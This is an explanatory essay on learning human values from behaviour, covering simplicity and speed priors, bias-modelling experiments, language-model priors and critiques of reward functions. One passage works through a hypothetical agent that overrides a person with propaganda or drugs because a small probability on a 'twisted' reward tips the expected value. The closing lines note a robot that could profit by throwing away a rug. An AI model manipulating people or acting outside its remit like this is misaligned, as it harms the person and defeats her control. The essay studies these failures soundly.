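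It also doesn't help with the negated pair, which may need no extra bits. Armstrong thought this pair alone was enough to make his case. Kokotajlo replied that one could defeat any use of Occam's razor in the same way, by reversing two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel out. That is true, but harmless in physics. If physicists had called the electron's charge positive and reversed every other charge too, their predictions would be the same, and nobody would need to know which convention was correct. The two minus signs in (−p, −R) also cancel when the learner predicts behaviour, but not when a robot discards the planner and maximises the reward on its own, which is what value learning was supposed to make possible.

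### Charging for time as well as length

A degenerate explanation might be short but slow to run, so perhaps a prior that also penalises computing time would exclude it. Kokotajlo thought such a speed prior was more suitable for a finite mind. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two versions, one that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length and another that adds the running time itself.

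The pair with zero reward survives both, since its planner only runs her policy and takes about as long as the policy does. The greedy planner with R_π is slower because it runs the policy five times, once to check each of the five actions. If the penalty is a logarithm, this adds only log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If the penalty is the running time itself, this could add an enormous amount. But if the planner can read the reward function's program, it can detect that the program is just her policy in a wrapper, and run the policy once.

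Neither version therefore scores the degenerate pairs much worse than the intended one. The intended pair could still score slightly better, and Kokotajlo maintained that it might under a speed prior. Shah said he felt no better about speed priors than about ordinary simplicity priors.

How a prior penalizes computing time can even determine whether a system seems to have goals. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares explanations in which a system pursues a reward with explanations in which it follows mechanical rules. If the prior penalizes the time needed to compute the rules but not the time the reward-seeking agent needs to plan, everything may look like an agent. The paper suggests compensating by, for example, penalizing the length of the reward function twice. This may be sensible, but the evidence doesn't determine how large the correction should be.

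Armstrong and Mindermann also reject penalising the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner. Penalising complicated reward functions favours the zero reward, and penalising complicated planners favours the greedy planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a new degenerate pair can meet this requirement by using the zero reward in some situations and R_π in others. Machine learning usually favours simplicity through regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. In his introduction to a repost of Armstrong's essay, Shah wrote that the proof doesn't clearly cover every such technique, although he considered it suggestive.

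### What an agent would do with all of them

Suppose now that an agent keeps every explanation and maximises the average reward, which minimises expected regret when its beliefs are fixed. Let w₁ be the probability of R, w₂ of −R, w₃ of R_π and w₄ of −R_π, with the rest on the reward of zero. The average is

(w₁ − w₂) × R + (w₃ − w₄) × R_π

Each reward function cancels against its own negative to the extent that the two are equally probable. The reward of zero adds nothing.

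For the woman with two snacks, R cancels completely, leaving a reward of about 0.05 for doing what she would have done. A robot that chooses her snack will therefore copy all of her behavior, including her bias. It will give her an apple when she has time and whatever is at the front of the shelf when she is rushed. The robot is 84% sure that she wants nothing, which doesn't change which snack it prefers but does weaken every preference. If fetching a snack used energy worth 0.1 on the same scale, the robot would stay where it was.

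For the woman whose intended pair takes 30 symbols, the weights in the table depend on the length of the negated pair. The table gives each weight relative to the least probable explanation, in which she wants to break her own rule. If the negated pair is one symbol shorter than the intended pair, the programs for the degenerate pairs can contain it instead, so they become one symbol shorter too.

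| Length of the negated pair | Net weight on R | Net weight on R_π | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol longer than the intended pair | 61,440 | 15 | Gives her what she values most |
| The same | 0 | 15 | Copies her, mistakes included |
| One symbol shorter | −61,440 | 15 | Gives her what she values least |

When the lengths are equal, R_π determines everything the robot does, although the robot gives it a probability of only about 0.01%. In a real language the two lengths would rarely match exactly, so the robot would usually end up strongly for or against her, for reasons that have nothing to do with her. The robot's copying of her therefore depends on a coincidence, though a designer who saw it might find it reassuring.

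The robot's behaviour also depends on whose actions R_π scores. If the robot acts in her place and R_π scores its actions, it imitates her. If R_π scores her own actions, she earns the full 1 at every step whatever the robot does, because π describes her behaviour in every situation. The robot then has no reason to treat her one way rather than another, except that it might try to keep her acting for as long as possible.

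Small probabilities can do more damage when the agent can change the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can override a person, for instance with propaganda or drugs, so that she pursues a new goal from then on. The agent may give a 1% probability to a "twisted" reward function, under which the new goal is what she really wants after the override. Suppose that leaving her alone is worth 10 under both reward functions, while overriding her is worth 9 under the ordinary one and 200 under the twisted one. The expected value of overriding her is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the agent overrides her. Since it can choose the new goal, it will look for one that is very easy to satisfy.

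### How far the argument reaches

The proof shows that a general preference for short explanations can't be relied on to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite, even with complete knowledge of her behaviour. A learner therefore needs more than data and a simplicity prior to infer values reliably. The result doesn't undermine methods that fix the human model in advance. A learner that assumes softmax choice with a positive β has already ruled out a person who systematically picks what she likes least, and it can use simplicity for everything else.

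Assuming a fixed human model has its own risks, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites two results that illustrate them. The first is that a learner that assumes softmax choice is guaranteed to find the right behaviour, even with unlimited data, only if people take the best action more often than any other. The second is that when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the human model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

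The conjecture about complexity is weaker than the proof, and Kokotajlo's replies show that two of the three arguments for it don't establish much. It still seems more likely true than false, mainly for the reason Shah gave. If people don't have a reward function in their heads, there is no particular reason to expect the shortest program for their behaviour to split into the values and mistakes that other people would recognise. Armstrong likewise describes the split as a way of looking at someone, not a natural fact about the world. Kokotajlo himself expects a good theory of the mind to have many components, and he expects that people will have to argue about which of them an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

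He does offer one case in which simplicity seems to work. A man says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective charities. Each of these could be a separate mistake, but it is simpler to suppose that he wants people to think he cares, and most of us would accept that explanation. However, this comparison assumes that he is reasonably good at getting what he wants. Without that assumption, he might equally hate being admired and keep failing to avoid it.

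Critics of the original essay suggested that a few obvious assumptions of this sort would solve the problem. One wrote that a man who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich has given good evidence that he didn't want to stab himself. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad explanation is easy to exclude, since doing so takes at most one bit. But he thought many other wrong reward functions would still be simpler than the right one, and that a designer who kept excluding them would eventually have written out the right one by hand. In a later talk he was more hopeful, guessing that the first 2% of the necessary assumptions might be the hardest, because a learner that had them could begin to use what psychologists have already written about which human tendencies are biases.

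## Assumptions that could supply what simplicity lacks

A woman runs for a bus, misses it and swears. She may have wanted to catch it, or she may have wanted to miss it and always plan against her own wishes. Both explanations fit what she did. A preference for simplicity may not favour the first, but nearly everyone who saw her would choose it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation.

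Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, suggests that people understand one another largely through empathy, by projecting their own beliefs and preferences onto the person they are watching. This would explain why observers with similar minds mostly agree about what someone wants, even though nobody can check their projections against a record of what that person wanted. A machine could try to copy this ability, but Armstrong worries that it might already need to know how to interpret people in order to find the part of human thinking that does so. Designers therefore have to supply some assumptions themselves and hope that a few are enough.

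### Assuming that people are nearly rational

One obvious assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The designer could add a list of known biases, but assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes people underestimate how long tasks take can infer that she wanted to finish on time. A learner that attributes the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

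Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and then added one of two further assumptions:

- The learner knows the rewards in some tasks. A neural network learns how the person turns those rewards into actions, and then looks for rewards that would explain her behaviour in other tasks.
- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal agent, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit her behaviour.

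The researchers tested both methods on 12 simulated demonstrators in random 14 × 14 grids. Six chose actions without noise. One of these was optimal, and the other five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The remaining six demonstrators were softmax versions of the same agents. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations, and the first method knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned when it planned with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how often the learner predicted the optimal agent's actions after the researchers moved the walls.

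| How the learner models the demonstrator | Reward, no noise | Reward, noise | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choice | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Assumes softmax choice | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 62% |
| Starts near optimal, then learns | 87% | 86% | 64% |
| Learns everything from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Assumes optimal choice, with a near-exact planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 26% |

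Averaged over all 12 demonstrators, the two learned planners earned 89.5% and 86.4%, compared with 79.7% for assuming softmax and 67.0% for assuming optimality. But Shah and colleagues concluded that neural planners lose far more through inaccuracy than they gain by learning the biases. This is true for the demonstrators without noise, where the near-exact planner did best. With noisy demonstrators, the near-exact planner did much worse than the learned planners, so the conclusion seems too pessimistic. The researchers did not test a near-exact planner that allowed for noise, which might have beaten everything else.

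The row for learning from scratch shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without a near-rational starting point, the network predicted actions better than any other method but learned almost nothing about the rewards. The near-exact planner did the reverse. Prediction is hard in these grids because several actions are often equally good, but the contrast still shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence that a learner has found someone's values.

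Both successful methods rely on assumptions that may fail for real people. Someone may use one rule of thumb for money and another for food, so her planner may not carry over from one task to the next. And to provide tasks with known rewards, somebody must already know what she wants in them.

If the learner does know a person's bias, the bias can even help. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole no matter how much the rewards near it are worth. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the learner can see which reward she values more.

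*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general assumption called resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. The learner's prior then favours planners that would be reasonable within those limits, and the learner can give more weight to decisions that someone thought about for longer. This would make it very unlikely that the woman at the bus stop was working hard to defeat her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann see some promise in the idea but expect it to be extremely difficult in practice, because a bias may be efficient only in the conditions in which people evolved, and only for what evolution selected for, which differs from what people want.

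### Assuming only a limit on mistakes

The limits that Kim and colleagues place on each demonstrator's mistakes require no account of how people go wrong. If the limit is ε, the learner keeps every reward function R for which

best achievable value under R − value of her behaviour under R ≤ ε

Suppose a woman always drinks tea, although she could have coffee or water, and each drink is worth between 0 and 1 to her. With ε = 0.2, the learner keeps every reward function under which no drink is worth over 0.2 more than tea. She may slightly prefer coffee, but tea can't be worth 0 if coffee is worth 1. If a second person with the same tastes and the same limit always drinks coffee, then tea and coffee must be within 0.2 of each other. The learner can therefore infer more about their shared values from both people's choices than from either person's alone, even though at least one of them is probably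 making a mistake.

Kim and colleagues prove that this can work even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. For each seriously wrong reward function, at least one demonstrator's limit must rule it out. This requires limits with little slack, but a limit that is too tight excludes the right reward function.

The researchers tested the method on 20 × 20 grids with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and walked past the others. The error was how far the truly best behaviour fell short when scored with the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while that of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given shortcut. When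 each new demonstrator instead knew all the earlier shortcuts and one more, the errors with 20 demonstrators were 0.002 for the method and 0.330 for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

A second test used a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

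The weak point is the limits, which the researchers supplied in the grid test but acknowledge may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results on other data. If those checks measure only how well the learner predicts behaviour, they can miss the error that Shah and colleagues found. A daily smoker who wants to quit falls far short of her own goals, and any limit loose enough to include her also allows reward functions under which she smokes because she likes it.

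Kim and colleagues choose, from the remaining reward functions, the one that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy. Their second normative assumption is that this baseline is much worse than the demonstrators' policy, which is often easy to accept.

### Looking inside the person

All these methods start from behaviour. A learner that could also see how someone reached a decision might need to assume less. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is a poker player, Alice, who holds two kings. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house, and only one of the 990 hands her opponent Bob could hold beats it. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand.

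She might have followed either of two algorithms. In the first, she wants the money, so she works out her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the second, she is attracted to Bob and wants to lose, hoping to flatter him with a big win, so she estimates her chance of winning from his manner and calls if it is *below* 50%. The same call is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions.

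| Access | What the learner knows | What it knows about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | What she would do in any situation | She calls |
| White-box | The steps that produce her behaviour | She compares a number with 0.5 and calls |
| Structured white-box | The steps and what they represent | The number is her chance of winning, and she wants it to be high (or low) |

White-box access to a brain isn't enough, because its variables aren't labelled. If the number in the second algorithm were Bob's chance of winning instead of Alice's, calling when it is below 50% would mean that she wants the money after all. Watching her in other games would help, for instance when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who infer motives from such behaviour already rely on many normative assumptions.

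In the discussion under Armstrong's essay, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not help unless the learner also had a function that turned a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases. There may be no part of the brain that such a function could simply read out. "Preferences" could be a summary that observers compute from many features at once, much as a team's style is a summary of how its players play together. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, as Armstrong points out, the brain often reuses its parts. Moral concerns about purity, for example, draw on some of the machinery of disgust.

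A designer could still narrow down the possible labels by adding rules, such as a rule that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Such rules exclude some absurd labellings, but each one is another normative assumption. The rule about preferences, for example, would mislabel a sudden change of heart.

### Asking people what their mistakes are

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, the learner already knows that a smoker would call her smoking a mistake. To conclude that smoking goes against her values, it still has to assume that her judgement is a better guide to them than her behaviour is. Most people would accept that assumption for smoking, but they might not for someone who calls every hour of rest a lapse.

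Self-assessment is also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Schuman and Ludwig in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. They also cite research that found people have blind spots about their own biases. If a different conversation beforehand would have changed the smoker's verdict, the learner needs a rule for choosing the conversation.

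Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, proposed separating values from biases by comparing what people do with what they approve of. Both should reflect the same values but partly different biases. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. A preference that appears in both is more likely to be a value, and one that appears in only one is more likely to be a bias. Martin expected a learner to still need some labelled examples of biases, but perhaps far fewer. The method would miss a prejudice that affects both actions and approval. It could also mistake a real preference for a bias if the person is ashamed of it.

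In another approach, people compare values instead of judging single choices. The talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes a "moral graph", in which the points are values and the links record broad agreement that one value is wiser than another in a particular context. This allows for learning, because the graph doesn't average a value someone now considers wiser with the one she has outgrown. But it assumes that such changes are usually improvements, and people who drift into a cult would also describe their new values as wiser.

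### Borrowing assumptions from a language model

Armstrong hoped that a few labelled examples of biases could help a learner interpret what people have written about one another's motives. Without such help, he argues, the learner could treat all this text as more behaviour to predict. His example is a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is worse than a united war effort by as much as war is worse than peace. A reader can learn about values from this remark only by considering who Herodotus was, what he had seen and how people and warfare have changed since.

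Language models seem to have learned many of these assumptions already. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that imitating human text may give the models an approximate grasp of concepts such as helpfulness and honesty. In 2024 they considered language models too limited to model people on their own, and recommended building them into more structured models of human decisions.

*AutoToM* (2025) does something of this kind with Bayesian theory of mind. A language model proposes what a person might believe or want, discards implausible candidates and estimates the probabilities, which the system then combines by Bayes' rule. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the idea to a person and a robot who see the same construction from different sides. The robot doesn't know what the person is trying to build. A language model generates plausible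 actions for each possible target, and the robot raises the probability of the targets for which these actions match what the person does. The robot also doesn't have to compute an optimal plan for every target.

Here the language model serves mainly as the human model in Bayes' rule. Its training text is mostly about people who try to get what they want, so it is unlikely to predict that someone who wants a tower will take one apart. This lets the designer assume near-rationality without writing it down. In a building task, though, the person has a definite target and the robot can check its guess. Success on such tasks is weaker evidence that the robot can infer goals nobody can check.

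A language model can also supply the prior over rewards. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward function for each robot task without seeing the official one, and the learner then added corrections. On one set of tasks, this prior performed best of the three tested. On another set, which involved walking, the language model chose the right quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but combined them in a way that rewarded standing still. The learner had to correct this before it could make progress, and it learned more slowly than with a crude prior based only on keeping the torso upright.

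Feedback could correct that mistake because the mistake affected behaviour, but it would not correct a wrong choice between values that predict the same behaviour. The language model's own biases matter in those cases. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models are more inclined to cooperate than people are and differ less from one another, so a prior based on them might give too little weight to selfish or unusual goals.

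In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) asked three small models which alphabet shift had produced some coded text. The text was random letters, so all 26 shifts were equally plausible. Every model still clearly favoured some shifts, and the pattern differed between models. Models may well differ in the same way on questions about values. At the fork in the path, the robot's choice depended on whether it gave the garden a probability above or below 10%, so replacing one language model with another could send the woman down the other path.

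### If there is no reward function to find

The proposals so far all assume that the right reward function exists and is merely hard to identify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility functions are at best approximate descriptions of what people prefer, partly because people can't always compare their values, as with the woman torn between music and law.

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, people first evaluate options by several standards, then weigh those standards against each other as far as they can, and then decide. This process produces their preferences, which depend on context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore consider reward learning unsuitable except for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. For a general assistant, they would instead target a standard that fits its role, such as what a good assistant would do.

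Spizzirri also doubts that people's values fit any single utility function, and adds that concepts change after designers have fixed them. An assistant might learn that consent means explicit approval, and then become so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, make the related point that general-purpose models have too many possible uses for anyone to list and check.

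If these critics are right, some questions about values have no answer until people settle them. The essay *Learning values, or defining them?* compares asking whether a teapot is orbiting between Earth and Mars with asking who won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which the referee allowed a goal that Maradona had scored with his hand. Only the second answer depends partly on someone's decision, in this case the referee's. *value learning in the absence of ground truth* suggests that much of ordinary life is like the match. Two people who both want the last cookie have no common unit for comparing how much they would enjoy it, so they settle into a convention that could have been different. An AI might learn to follow such conventions without first finding a correct set of values.

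But an agent may not need an exact target. The coffee robot takes the detour whenever the penalty for a stain is more than 17.1 points. The robot still makes the right choice if it believes the penalty is 20 when the true figure is 60, or if the owner has no exact figure in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor.

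The approximation becomes less safe as the agent gains options that nobody considered when choosing the approximation. If the robot could throw the rug away, doing so would raise the value of each later delivery from 7.29 to 9, and a reward function based only on coffee and stains includes no penalty for doing so.
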